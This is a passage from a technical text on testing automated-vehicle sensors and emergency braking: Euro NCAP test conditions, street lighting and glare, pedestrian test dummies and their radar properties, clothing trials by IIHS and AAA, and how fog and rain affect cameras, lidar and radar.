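Standard tests, by contrast, keep the surroundings bare. Euro NCAP bars other vehicles, roadside equipment and people within 5 metres of the test path if they could disturb the sensors, except for lighting columns at night. The vehicle may not pass under bridges or overhead signs. The background must be plain, such as vegetation, sky or a fence of one colour, with no shiny surfaces or vehicle-like shapes. In straight-road braking tests, lane lines parallel to the path must generally be at least 3 metres away, whereas the lines of a normal 3.5-metre lane are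 1.75 metres from its centre.

Some systems may need their sensors calibrated in a much richer environment than the plain surface on which the car may be tested. If the manufacturer asks, the laboratory calibrates them before the test by driving the car for up to 100 km on urban and rural roads, among traffic and roadside furniture.

Euro NCAP puts some clutter back through its robustness layers, which are controlled variations on the standard tests. For these, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact layouts. In the pedestrian tests, the added object can be:

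- a streetlight 23 cm thick, a traffic-light pole of 12 cm or a signpost of 7 cm
- a litter bin or an electrical cabinet
- two parked bicycles, 1 metre apart
- four bollards, also 1 metre apart
- a pedestrian standing still
- a dark SUV parked just beyond the crossing point

The bollards and the signpost closely match what Petersson and colleagues proposed after studying crash scenes.

Most of these objects stand about 2.5 metres to the side of the vehicle's centre line and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path, and this position determines when they interfere. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian who is crossing at 5 km/h and would be struck a quarter of the way across its front. Seen from the centre of the windscreen, the pedestrian passes behind a streetlight in this position about 1.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 22 metres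 away. The pole hides a strip about 24 cm wide, so it splits or narrows the pedestrian's outline when the system should be preparing to brake.

A parked SUV stands 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the path, so the camera has to find a person against a dark background and the radar has to separate the person's faint echo from the SUV's strong one. But each layout generally adds only one kind of object, so it does not test the combinations that Petersson and colleagues found at crash scenes.

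### Street lighting and darkness

Euro NCAP's early tests of braking for pedestrians took place only in daylight. In *Assessment of pedestrian AEB systems under night-time light conditions*, Broos, Op den Camp and Frias Goyenechea (2016) pointed out that 48% of pedestrian deaths in 23 EU countries in 2008 occurred at night. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, they developed a way to reproduce measured street lighting on a test track.

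Current night tests follow Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025). Its lighting represents a main urban road with traffic at 30 to 60 km/h and takes its values from the European street lighting standard. With every lamp off, the background light must be below 1 lux. The laboratory then switches on a row of LED lamps 5 metres high, 25 metres apart and 4 metres to the side of the vehicle's path. These must produce an average of 19 ± 3 lux over eleven points along that path, and more than 5 lux at every measured point on the pedestrian's path. When the pedestrian comes from the far side, two more lamps raise the average to 25 ± 5 lux.

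A technician checks these values with a calibrated light meter close to the ground, before and after each full test series. A sloping surface would tilt the lamps, so the laboratory also checks the straight-line distance from the lamps next to the pedestrian to the vehicle's path. On the near side, this distance should be √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 metres.

A road can meet the average lighting requirement for the vehicle's path and still be unevenly lit. For example, six points at 28 lux and five at 8 lux average about 19 lux, so a road with alternating bright and dark patches would meet it. A camera that adjusts its exposure as it passes through these patches might perform differently than it would on an evenly lit road.

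The position of the lamps matters as well as their total light. The pedestrian crosses midway between two identical lamps, 12.5 metres from each along the road, so both contribute equally to the light measured on the ground there. Only the lamp nearer the approaching vehicle lights the side of the pedestrian that faces the camera. The farther lamp lights the pedestrian's other side and the road behind. If the nearer lamp failed and the farther one became twice as bright, the ground reading midway between them would stay the same, but the pedestrian would appear as a silhouette. Keeping the lamps in fixed positions avoids this problem, but the test then covers only one of the many arrangements found on real streets.

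A light meter can also miss differences in spectrum. Lux weights each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye, while a camera has its own colour filters and may respond to some infrared. Two lamps with the same lux reading can therefore produce different signals in the camera. Euro NCAP narrows the range by requiring LEDs with a colour temperature of 3,500 to 5,500 kelvin, from warm to fairly cool white. Many older streets have sodium lamps, whose yellow light makes clothes of different colours look alike. If the ODD includes such streets, the developer needs to test under sodium lamps too.

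Euro NCAP requires night tests to run without street lighting when the pedestrian walks along the road in the same direction as the car. A robustness layer also repeats daytime tests in darkness of 1 lux, with realistic lights on the target. The car's own headlights provide much of the useful light in these conditions, so the same camera could perform worse in a car with dimmer headlights.

### Oncoming headlights and low sun

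Glare puts something very bright next to something very dark, and a camera can record only a limited ratio between them, called its dynamic range. For example, a headlight that sends 500 candelas towards the camera from a lens with an area of 50 cm² has a luminance of 100,000 candelas per square metre. A pedestrian's dark coat that receives 5 lux and reflects 5% of it has a luminance of about 0.08 candelas per square metre, so the headlight is about 1.3 million times brighter.

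A camera with a range of 100,000 to one could not record both the headlight and the pedestrian's coat in a single image. Exposing for the headlight would leave the coat black, and exposing for the coat would turn the headlight into a white patch. Many vehicle cameras extend their range by combining several exposures, but light scattered inside the lens or by dirt on the windscreen can still obscure the pedestrian. A test therefore needs the right brightness ratio and the right angle between the light and the pedestrian, as well as the right number of lux.

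Euro NCAP uses a real car to reproduce oncoming headlights. The laboratory parks it in the oncoming lane with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path, and keeps the streetlights on. In the version where the pedestrian comes from the far side, they walk directly in front of these headlights, so the camera has to detect someone lit from behind.

Using a stationary car makes the test easy to repeat, but the glare builds up more slowly than it would with two moving cars. If both cars were moving at 50 km/h instead of just one, the glare would build up twice as fast, and the camera would have half as long to adjust its exposure. A real oncoming car may also dip and rise on an uneven road or leave its high beams on, and a wet road would add reflections.

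Low sun is much harder to stage, and standard daytime tests avoid it. Euro NCAP requires more than 2,000 lux of even natural light without strong shadows, and does not allow driving towards or away from direct sun. Euro NCAP's robustness layer covers sun glare, but manufacturers demonstrate performance with field data from public roads, and the protocol does not provide for checking this on a track.

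A developer can test perception in low sun on a proving ground by waiting for the right time of day, but the opportunities are short. At 50° north around the equinoxes, the sun takes about an hour to sink the last 10° to the horizon, and moves 12° sideways as it does so. On an east-west track, this gives about an hour of low sun in the evening and another in the morning, if the sky is clear. In late June the sun sets 38° north of due west, outside the view of a camera that faces west along the track and covers 26° to either side, so the developer would need a track that runs in another direction.

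A lamp is available at any time, but unlike sunlight, its light changes as the vehicle moves. The sun is so far away that its brightness and direction stay constant along a straight road. If a car drives from 60 metres to 30 metres away from a lamp, the light reaching the camera becomes four times as strong. The lamp also has to be the right size. The sun appears about half a degree across, so a lamp 10 metres away should be about 9 cm wide, and very few lamps of that size are bright enough. Mounting the lamp on the vehicle would keep the distance constant, but the lamp's direction would then follow every turn of the vehicle.

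Bringing sunlight indoors is another option. Among the indoor weather chambers that Régnier and colleagues reviewed, only PAVIN in Clermont-Ferrand could use direct sunlight as well as artificial light. Sunlight has the correct spectrum, but the developer again has to wait for the sun to reach the required angle.

### The IDIADA and Euro NCAP experiment

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (2026), Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured on a proving ground how much these variations change what sensors detect. Most of the researchers work at the Spanish test company IDIADA, and one works at Euro NCAP. They fitted a four-door saloon with one production-grade camera and one production radar, then compared standard tests with versions that had a robustness layer.

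The camera sat in the centre of the windscreen and covered 52° horizontally. The radar sat in the front grille and covered 9° to either side at long range, up to 250 metres, and 60° to either side within 20 metres. Both sensors produced lists of detected objects. Robots drove the car along the prescribed path. As reference data, satellite receivers with correction signals measured the target's position relative to the car to within 2 cm.

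All the tests used a car as the target. Some changed the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading, which Euro NCAP classes as tests of the vehicle's decisions. Others added clutter or took place in darkness, which Euro NCAP classes as tests of perception.

To compare a sensor with the reference, Perez and colleagues interpolated the reference positions to the exact times of the sensor's outputs. For each output, they kept only the detection nearest to the target's true position, and discarded it if it was off by more than both 5 metres and 15% of the true distance. A detection could therefore be off by up to 5 metres for a target 20 metres away, and by up to 15 metres for a target 100 metres away.

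They then calculated the detection rate, the share of sensor outputs that contained a detection of the target. For those detections, they also calculated the lengthwise and sideways errors in position and speed. They grouped the results by distance, in steps of 1 metre for individual tests, 10 metres for comparisons between tests and 50 metres for the overall summary.

This method is suitable for comparing conditions, but it leaves out some kinds of error. Because it keeps only the nearest detection, it does not count ghosts elsewhere in the scene. The analysis also did not score whether the sensor labelled the object as a car. A large distance error can count as a missed detection, as it can under the nuScenes limit.

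Darkness had the largest effect. The camera detected the target less often and made larger errors in estimating its distance and speed. Changing the target's heading also made the camera detect the target less often at 100 to 150 metres and estimate its distance less accurately below 100 metres. The other variations did not significantly affect the camera.

The radar was almost unaffected by any of the changes, as Perez and colleagues expected for a sensor that emits its own radio waves. Turning a stationary target did change the sideways position it measured. Clutter near a stationary target slightly changed the error in distance, and so did the target's speed when it approached head-on or when the test car turned across its path.

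The effect of heading is informative because Euro NCAP did not intend that variation to test perception. The effect may arise because turning the target changes its outline. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.2 metres long looks 1.8 metres across from directly behind, but about 3.1 metres across when turned by 20°, which is within the current protocol. Software that infers distance from apparent width could misjudge the distance, and radar might receive its strongest echo from a different part of the body. If a vehicle brakes late for a turned target, the cause could be its sensors or its decisions, and a test of the complete vehicle cannot show which.

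Tests in which the target crossed the car's path at a junction produced little useful information, because in most of them neither sensor detected the target early enough for a comparison of the conditions. The camera's field of view was too narrow, and the car had no radars at its corners. These tests therefore don't show that the added variations are harmless at junctions.

From these results, Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning their control software, without buying more accurate sensors. The evidence supports this for small changes in the target's movement but is weaker for darkness. The camera performed so much worse in the dark that Perez and colleagues expect the new tests to lead suppliers to improve it. Combining the camera with radar may make up for the loss when the target is a car, but pedestrians return a much weaker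 radar echo, and the study did not include pedestrian targets.

The study was also limited to one example of each sensor at one proving ground, and it did not include lidar. Different headlights on the saloon might have changed the camera's results in the dark. The study excluded rain, fog and sun glare because manufacturers demonstrate these with field data. Based on earlier research, Perez and colleagues expect weather and appearance to affect perception significantly.

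They also left out changes to the target's colour and shape. Sensor software is trained on real cars, but track tests use a soft imitation whose standard version has suitable visual and radar properties. If the system missed an altered version, the tester could not tell whether it would also miss a real car of that colour or shape, or had only stopped recognising the imitation as a car.

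## Standing in for people and vehicles

A vehicle may hit what it is supposed to avoid in a test, so laboratories use test targets, which are soft bodies that look to the sensors like a person, cycle or vehicle and survive a collision. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three production cars towards a dummy, and the cars hit it in 99 of 167 runs.

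Targets also have to limit damage to the test vehicle. Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Autonomous Emergency Brake System Testing* that a collision that knocks a sensor slightly out of line can affect every later run. ISO (2018), in Part 2 of its ISO 19206 series, calls for pedestrian targets that cause only cosmetic damage at 60 km/h and that technicians can repair on site with hand tools. The adult version of 4activeSystems' *4activePA*, a pedestrian target that Euro NCAP uses, is 1.8 metres tall but weighs less than 7 kg, according to its data sheet.

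The 60 km/h limit restricts which parts of an ODD a collision test can cover. Hitting the same target at 130 km/h would involve (130/60)², or 4.7, times as much energy. A developer testing at motorway speed would need to steer away or brake before reaching the target. This is acceptable if the metric is detection distance, because the measurement is complete by then.

### Matching a person for each sensor

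For cameras, the most important properties are size, posture and contrast with the background. ISO 19206-2 specifies two figures, a walking man of average size and a running child of six or seven. The adult leans forward about 5° and the child about 12°. ISO recommends a black long-sleeved T-shirt and blue jeans, loose enough to look natural but not so loose that they flutter.

Lidar depends on how strongly the surface reflects near-infrared light, and two shirts that both look black can reflect very different amounts of it. The specification that Lemmen and colleagues describe requires clothing and skin to reflect 40–60% of light at a wavelength of 850 nanometres. A large surface that reflects too strongly can overload the lidar's receiver when it is close to the vehicle.

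Thermal cameras detect body heat, which most dummies lack. Lemmen and colleagues proposed a skin temperature of 32 °C, but ISO made thermal requirements optional. Testing a vehicle that relies on a thermal camera requires a heated target, which 4activeSystems offers as an option.

### Radar cross section

Radar cross section (RCS) expresses the strength of an object's echo as an area. It is the area that would return the same echo if it caught all the radar power falling on it and scattered that power equally in every direction. Engineers usually give RCS in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm), which is 10 × log₁₀ of the area in square metres. An RCS of −5.5 dBsm is therefore about 0.28 m².

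The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a radar's maximum detection distance rises with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section (RCS). If background noise is the only limit, a radar can detect a dummy with twice a person's RCS from about 1.19 times as far away (2^(1/4)). A radar that can detect the person up to 80 metres away would detect the dummy up to about 95 metres away.

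When researchers began specifying a dummy, published average radar cross-sections for people ranged from −8 to +4.8 dBsm, a 19-fold difference. To get better values, a European project measured people and dummies on a turntable at a laboratory in Ispra, Italy, in August 2012. In the 76–81 GHz band, two people in cotton clothes averaged −6.1 and −6.9 dBsm over all directions. In thick raincoats they averaged −3.5 and −4.8 dBsm, so the coats strengthened their echoes by 60–80%. Lemmen and colleagues recommend −5.5 dBsm for an adult target, the average over both people and three outfits. Because only two people were measured, the results give little information about how much people vary.

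The echo also has to come from the right parts of the body. One foam dummy had patches of aluminium tape, and its echo fluctuated strongly as it turned. Another wore a fabric and aluminium suit that reflected from its whole surface, and its echo pattern was much closer to a person's. The difference matters most when a vehicle turns at a junction, because its view of the pedestrian keeps changing.

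A walking person's limbs also move at different speeds from the torso, so their radar echoes have slightly different frequency shifts. Some radar software can use this effect, called micro-Doppler, to recognise pedestrians. A dummy with rigid legs cannot reproduce this effect. For targets with moving legs, ISO requires a spread of speeds comparable to a real pedestrian's.

### From measurements of people to an approved target

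For a target's radar properties to be approved under ISO 19206-2, a laboratory measures human subjects, sets upper and lower limits from the results, and checks that the target's RCS stays between them. The manufacturer then issues a certificate listing the sensor technologies the target suits. A target can be valid for cameras and radar but not for thermal cameras, so testers need to compare the certificate with the sensors on their vehicle.

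Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found gaps in this procedure in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*. ISO 19206-2 shows example limits for one unnamed radar, but it gives no formula for them and does not state what share of measurements must fall within them. Two laboratories could therefore judge the same dummy differently.

For the US road safety agency NHTSA, Rossman and colleagues also tested whether a dummy's radar echo stays the same from one day to the next. Over ten sessions, they drove a robotic cart carrying two automotive radars towards an adult and a child dummy, from 40 metres away to 4 metres. They set the radars at three heights, and took the dummies apart and rebuilt them between sessions.

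Every measurement fell within the example limits when the adult was side-on. When the adult faced the cart, all of one radar's measurements fell within the limits in nine of ten sessions, but only 35% did in the remaining session. In an earlier series with the radars at a single height, the share within the limits ranged from 7% to 100%.

Echoes from metal calibration reflectors changed little, so Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummies. Reflections off the ground may also have contributed, since they affect a tall dummy differently from a small reflector. In either case, radar results should be more repeatable for a pedestrian crossing the road, who is side-on to the vehicle, than for one walking along it. In October 2024, ISO registered a project to revise the pedestrian standard.

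Other parts of the series cover cars and cycles. Part 3 (ISO, 2021) specifies a three-dimensional car target that a vehicle can approach from any direction. Part 4 (ISO, 2020) includes the micro-Doppler effects of turning wheels and pedalling legs. Euro NCAP uses a dummy car called the Global Vehicle Target, and the laboratory verifies its properties at the start of each test series.

### Moving platforms

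The target also needs a mechanism to carry it across the road. An overhead gantry moves a hanging dummy precisely and can pull it clear just before an impact. However, it suits only crossing scenarios, and a camera may detect its ropes or rods. Cables and rails need no overhead structure, but they also limit the dummy to a fixed path.

A self-propelled platform can follow almost any path, but the vehicle under test must be able to drive over it. The platform's metal parts are also close to the dummy and can add to the radar echo. ISO therefore requires radar-absorbing material or a similar measure at the mounting, and recommends colours that blend into the road. 4activeSystems (2023) describes a platform that has a very low radar return and can be driven over by a fully loaded 40-tonne truck.

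The platform has to reach the collision point at the same time as the vehicle. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring association AAA, the car transmitted its position to the platform over a wireless link. The dummy started 4 metres from the centre of the car's path, accelerated over the first metre, and covered the remaining 3 metres at a steady 5 km/h.

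The steady walk took about 2.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h covers 24 metres. If the acceleration was constant, the dummy began to move when the car was about 40 metres away. Software that recognises people partly by their movement would have had little movement to detect before then.

Platforms also raise the dummy. ISO recommends that the shoes be no more than 25 mm above the road, while AAA's platform raised the dummy by about 3 inches (76 mm). With the single camera from the earlier sloping-road example, a dummy 30 metres away would appear to be at 30.5 metres with a 25 mm gap and at 31.7 metres with a 76 mm gap. Shrouds around the feet can hide the gap.

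### Developing the Euro NCAP pedestrian target

Euro NCAP planned to start rating pedestrian braking in 2016, so research groups, carmakers and suppliers worked together on a common dummy. In July 2012, they compared 12 candidates, dressed in identical jeans and shirts, at the German road research institute BASt. Test engineers used 16 vehicles with different sensors and marked each dummy from 1 (very comparable to a human) to 4 (not comparable), based on live sensor readings and on whether the system reacted.

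The dummies closest to the draft specification did best. Posture was particularly important. The sensors generally recognised child dummies less well than adult ones. These marks were subjective, and Lemmen and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrolled backgrounds may explain some of the apparent differences between dummies.

*The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB* (Grover, Avery and Knight, 2015) reports that a rigid dummy from the company 4A became the leading candidate. It survived repeated impacts at 60 km/h, and cameras recognised it well. However, vehicles performed differently at the test sites in Austria and the UK, possibly because the backgrounds gave different contrast.

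The dummy returned a stronger radar echo than a real pedestrian, which lowered the Mercedes E-Class software's confidence that it had detected a person. Other manufacturers' software did not have this problem. An echo that is too strong can therefore make a dummy easier for some systems to recognise and harder for others.

At two workshops in late 2014, manufacturers brought instrumented vehicles to test different versions of the dummy. The developers changed its internal parts and one foot to adjust the radar echo. They chose a black top, blue trousers and black hair as the most suitable colours against a range of backgrounds.

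Carmakers accepted this dummy for the sensors of the time but expected future radars to check for moving limbs. *Auto industry develops articulated pedestrian dummy* (Thornton, 2016) reports that European associations of carmakers and suppliers worked with equipment makers to develop an articulated one. In an early version, the feet were too high, and systems recognised the child dummy less well than the rigid version, probably because of its posture. Euro NCAP has since certified targets with moving legs from more than one maker. Humanetics' target has magnetic joints for quick reassembly, and the adult version can walk at 3, 5 or 8 km/h (Humanetics, 2025).

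This process partly adapted the dummy to the systems it would later test. That makes comparisons between cars fairer, because a quirk of the dummy is less likely to determine the result. But it may have made the dummy easier to recognise than many real pedestrians, such as someone in a grey coat in front of a grey wall. Grover and colleagues also warned that nobody knew whether properties tuned in daylight would represent a person at night.

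### Detectors trained on people but tested on dummies

Developers train camera detectors mainly on images of real people. A dummy may be harder for such a detector to recognise because it has no facial expression and its movements are stiff. It may also be easier, because it has a clear outline, a standard posture and no bags or umbrella. An engineer cannot tell which effect is stronger by looking at the dummy.

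Developers can also train a detector on the test dummy. *Zeus* (2020), which describes a student team's winning entry in a self-driving competition, reports that the team had trained its detector on an adult dummy. In the competition, the car also encountered a child dummy that was not in the training data. It detected the child dummy only within 15 metres, but detected a second pedestrian from over 40 metres. The team attributed the shorter range to the child dummy's size and position. Training on the dummy is sensible preparation for a competition, but in a safety test it would make a pass weaker evidence that the vehicle can detect people.

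Few published measurements compare dummies directly with people. The marks from 2012 are subjective and come from older software, and the turntable measurements cover only radar and two people.

Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, ran 148 tests at 35 to 80 mph with several soft car targets and a real car. Collision warnings were consistent across all the tests. This gives some reassurance that soft targets can stand in for real cars, but the targets were all stationary and the study involved only one vehicle model.

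A developer with access to the object list could make the missing comparison safely. With the test vehicle parked, a person and a dummy in the same clothes could take turns crossing its view at several distances. If the system detected the dummy from 45 metres but people from only 35, it would meet the 40-metre criterion used earlier for a vehicle at 50 km/h when tested with the dummy, but would detect real pedestrians too late.

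### The IIHS clothing trial

Kidd and Spivey ran their trial for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three used cameras, and two also had radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h at night towards an adult dummy crossing from the near or far side of the road.

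The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The strips followed a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Road lighting at the crossing averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux at 1.5 metres above the ground. Two directions, four outfits and three light levels gave 24 conditions with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams on the unlit road, with the dummy in black.

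Each car made up to three runs per condition. The researchers stopped early if the system showed a pattern of not responding, or if the car slowed by no more than 3 km/h, or by at least 37 km/h, twice in a row. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed, combining both crossing directions:

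| Outfit | Road lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | none | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
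| Reflective strips | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the reflective strips at any light level, although both slowed for plain black clothing under 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape. Under 10 lux, the Mazda slowed by 58% for the jacket and 31% for black clothing, while the Honda did not slow for the jacket but slowed by 9% for black clothing.

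The smaller differences are less certain. Each average comes from about four runs, and Kidd and Spivey did not test for statistical significance. Chance could explain why the Honda slowed less for white clothing under 20 lux than under 10.

In its standard tests, IIHS dresses the dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, much as ISO recommends. The CR-V had been rated "advanced" in the standard night tests, but it did not slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road with low beams, or for a dummy in the jacket under any test condition. Its rating with the standard outfit was therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to other clothes.

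### AAA's tests of high-visibility clothing

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, not on black. AAA tested this combination with a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models, the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. The adult dummy wore either its standard clothing or a high-visibility shirt and trousers that met the strictest US class for such clothing. Each car approached at 40 km/h by day and by night, with low beams on and no street lighting at night. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the car avoided the dummy.

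| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore standard clothing and in 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothing. The totals are close because the Accord did worse with the high-visibility clothing and the Malibu did better.

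Five runs are too few to be sure about any one car. The Accord gave a warning in three of the five night runs with standard clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing had no effect, all three warnings would fall in the standard-clothing runs about 8% of the time. The CR-V's failure to slow for reflective clothing makes a real effect more plausible, although the CR-V is a different model and may use different software.

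Whether a car avoids the dummy also depends on more than perception. In one run, the Malibu warned of the dummy in high-visibility clothing from 18 metres away but still hit it at 16.5 km/h. In another, it warned from only 11 metres away and avoided the dummy. In daylight, the Tesla warned of the dummy in standard clothing every time but never applied automatic braking. It avoided the dummy three times because the driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning, which slowed the car.

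AAA had run similar night tests in 2019, when earlier versions of these four cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs. Avoiding it in 12 of 20 runs is a large improvement, but tests with a standard dummy cannot show how much of it comes from better detection of people and how much from tuning to the dummy. Crash statistics are better evidence on this point because they involve real pedestrians.

### What carries over to automated driving

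Both trials tested driver assistance, which brakes only when a collision is imminent and leaves the driver responsible. Automated vehicles would normally slow down earlier, and many have lidar and more cameras. The collision rates therefore do not predict how automated vehicles would perform.

Automated vehicles are more likely to share the sensitivity to clothing, because they also use camera detectors trained on examples. Adding radar or lidar does not necessarily solve the problem. Two of the three IIHS cars had radar and two repeatedly hit the dummy, so at least one car with radar repeatedly hit it. Lidar measures a person's shape directly, but reflective strips return much more light than ordinary cloth and might overload its receiver at close range.

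A developer whose ODD includes roadworks should test with targets in the clothing that local road workers wear, by day and by night. A missed detection matters more in an automated vehicle because there may be no driver watching the road.

### Standard targets or varied ones

Using a few standard targets makes results comparable. If two laboratories use the same dummy in the same clothes, a difference between two cars' results is more likely to come from the cars. Standard targets also reduce the amount of testing, because each new version needs its own measurements and each new outfit adds runs. In the IIHS trial, using four outfits increased the number of low-beam conditions from 6 to 24.

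But standard targets cover a narrow part of the ODD. Neither of the two dummies in ISO 19206-2 represents a wheelchair user or someone pushing a pram. Kidd and Spivey warn that the requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them, and recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothing. Doric (2017), in *A generalised approach to active pedestrian safety testing*, proposes a method that varies the target's characteristics along with the environment and the driver's behaviour.

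A test programme can do both by scoring every vehicle on the standard target and then adding runs with other outfits. If it chooses the outfits from a published range without announcing which ones in advance, manufacturers will have less reason to tune their systems to a single appearance.

Varying the targets does not solve the problem Perez and colleagues raised, that a system may no longer recognise an altered dummy as a person. Comparing the dummy with a real person, using a parked vehicle, can help. If the system detects a real person in reflective strips but misses the dummy wearing them, the problem is probably the dummy. If it misses both, the developer has found a weakness that could affect real pedestrians.

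## Producing rain, fog and snow

Rain, fog and snow change the air between the vehicle and a test target, and they wet the road and the sensors. Engineers can produce fog and rain on demand in a weather chamber or on an outdoor track with sprinklers. They can set the density of the fog or the intensity of the rain fairly easily, but have more difficulty matching the size and speed of the drops, which can matter just as much to cameras and lidar.

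### How water disturbs each sensor

Drops in the air scatter light, so a camera receives less light from a pedestrian and more stray light from the rest of the scene. This lowers contrast and spreads a glow around lamps. Lidar loses light on the way to the target and back, and drops close to the sensor can return enough of a pulse to look like objects. In the fog tests for *LIBRE* (2020), a public collection of lidar recordings, echoes from the fog formed a ring of points around each lidar. Beyond the ring, the lidars detected little except highly reflective surfaces.

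Radar waves at 77 GHz are about 3.9 mm long, several hundred times the diameter of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely affects them. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, so rain affects them more. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review studies in which radar generally withstood rain better than cameras or lidar, but still lost some signal and picked up false echoes from the drops.

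A film of water on the road acts like a mirror. A camera may record an upside-down image of a car below the real one, and lidar pulses that strike the film at a shallow angle mostly reflect away from the vehicle, so the road surface can vanish from the point cloud. Tyres also throw the water up as spray. Drops on a camera lens or lidar window bend and block light, and they stay in front of the sensor as the vehicle moves.

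### Fog density and droplet size

In uniform fog, each metre removes the same share of the light that is left, so the share remaining after d metres is e^(−βd). The number β is the extinction coefficient. By definition, 5% of the light remains at a distance equal to the meteorological optical range (MOR):

e^(−β × MOR) = 0.05, so β = ln 20 / MOR, or about 3 / MOR

For an MOR of 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre. A lidar pulse that travels to a target 40 metres away and back crosses 80 metres of fog. The echo is therefore e^(−2β × 40), or about 0.8%, as strong as it would be in clear air.

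Even in clear air, the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance. With both effects combined, a lidar that can just detect a wall at 200 metres in clear air could detect it at only about 31 metres in this fog.

MOR describes how fog weakens visible light, and these figures assume that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light equally. The accuracy of that assumption depends on droplet size. Mie theory, the standard description of how spheres scatter light, predicts that droplets much larger than the wavelength remove nearly the same share of light at every wavelength, while for droplets close to the wavelength in size, the share varies sharply with wavelength.

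By a common approximation to Mie theory, a droplet 8 micrometres (µm) across removes about the same amount of light at 905 nanometres, a typical lidar wavelength, as at 550 nanometres, which is green. A 1 µm droplet removes about 60% as much at 905 nanometres as at 550. In a fog made entirely of 1 µm droplets with the same MOR of 50 metres, the lidar would receive about 5% of its clear-air echo instead of 0.8%. At 1,550 nanometres, which some newer lidars use, it would receive about a third.

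Natural fog droplets range from a few to tens of micrometres, according to *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024). The hall of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) in Tsukuba produces droplets of 7.5 µm. The PAVIN chamber in Clermont-Ferrand can imitate two natural types, radiation fog, which forms as the ground cools at night, and advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface. Régnier and colleagues list droplets of 0.8 µm for radiation fog and 0.8 to 8 µm for advection fog, while *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean diameters of 2 and 6 µm. The disagreement over radiation fog matters because infrared light behaves differently from visible light at those droplet sizes.

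In their inventory, Régnier and colleagues found that fog droplets in the CARISSMA test hall in Ingolstadt were mainly below 1 µm, compared with 3 to 6 µm in natural fog. A 905-nanometre lidar would probably detect objects at a longer range in that fog than in natural fog with the same meteorological optical range (MOR), so a pass in the hall would be weaker evidence than a pass in natural fog at that MOR.

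### Rain intensity and drop size

Rain intensity is the depth of water that falls in an hour. Rain at 10 mm/h delivers 10 litres an hour to each square metre. *Test Sites*, which describes the facilities used for a weather dataset called REHEARSE, equates 120 mm/h with the peaks of severe thunderstorms in Europe.

Heavier rain has more drops and also larger ones. The classic description is the Marshall–Palmer distribution, in which the number of drops of diameter D, per cubic metre of air and per millimetre of diameter, is

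N(D) = 8,000 × e^(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1 × R^(−0.21)

D is in millimetres and R is the rain intensity in mm/h. The formula gives about 20 drops larger than 2 mm per cubic metre at 10 mm/h and about 120 at 50 mm/h, so five times the intensity produces about six times as many of these drops. The formula describes an average, and individual showers can differ considerably from it.

Larger drops also fall faster. In still air, a 0.5 mm drop falls at about 2 metres per second, a 1 mm drop at 4, a 2 mm drop at 6.5 and a 5 mm drop at 9.

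Two rains of equal intensity can therefore look very different to a sensor. A rain gauge records the volume of water that reaches the ground, but a light beam encounters the cross-sections of the drops that are in the air at that moment. If all the drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, the number in each cubic metre is R divided by (π/6)D³v. Each large drop removes light equal to about twice its own cross-section, or (π/2)D². Multiplying the two gives

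β = 3R / (Dv)

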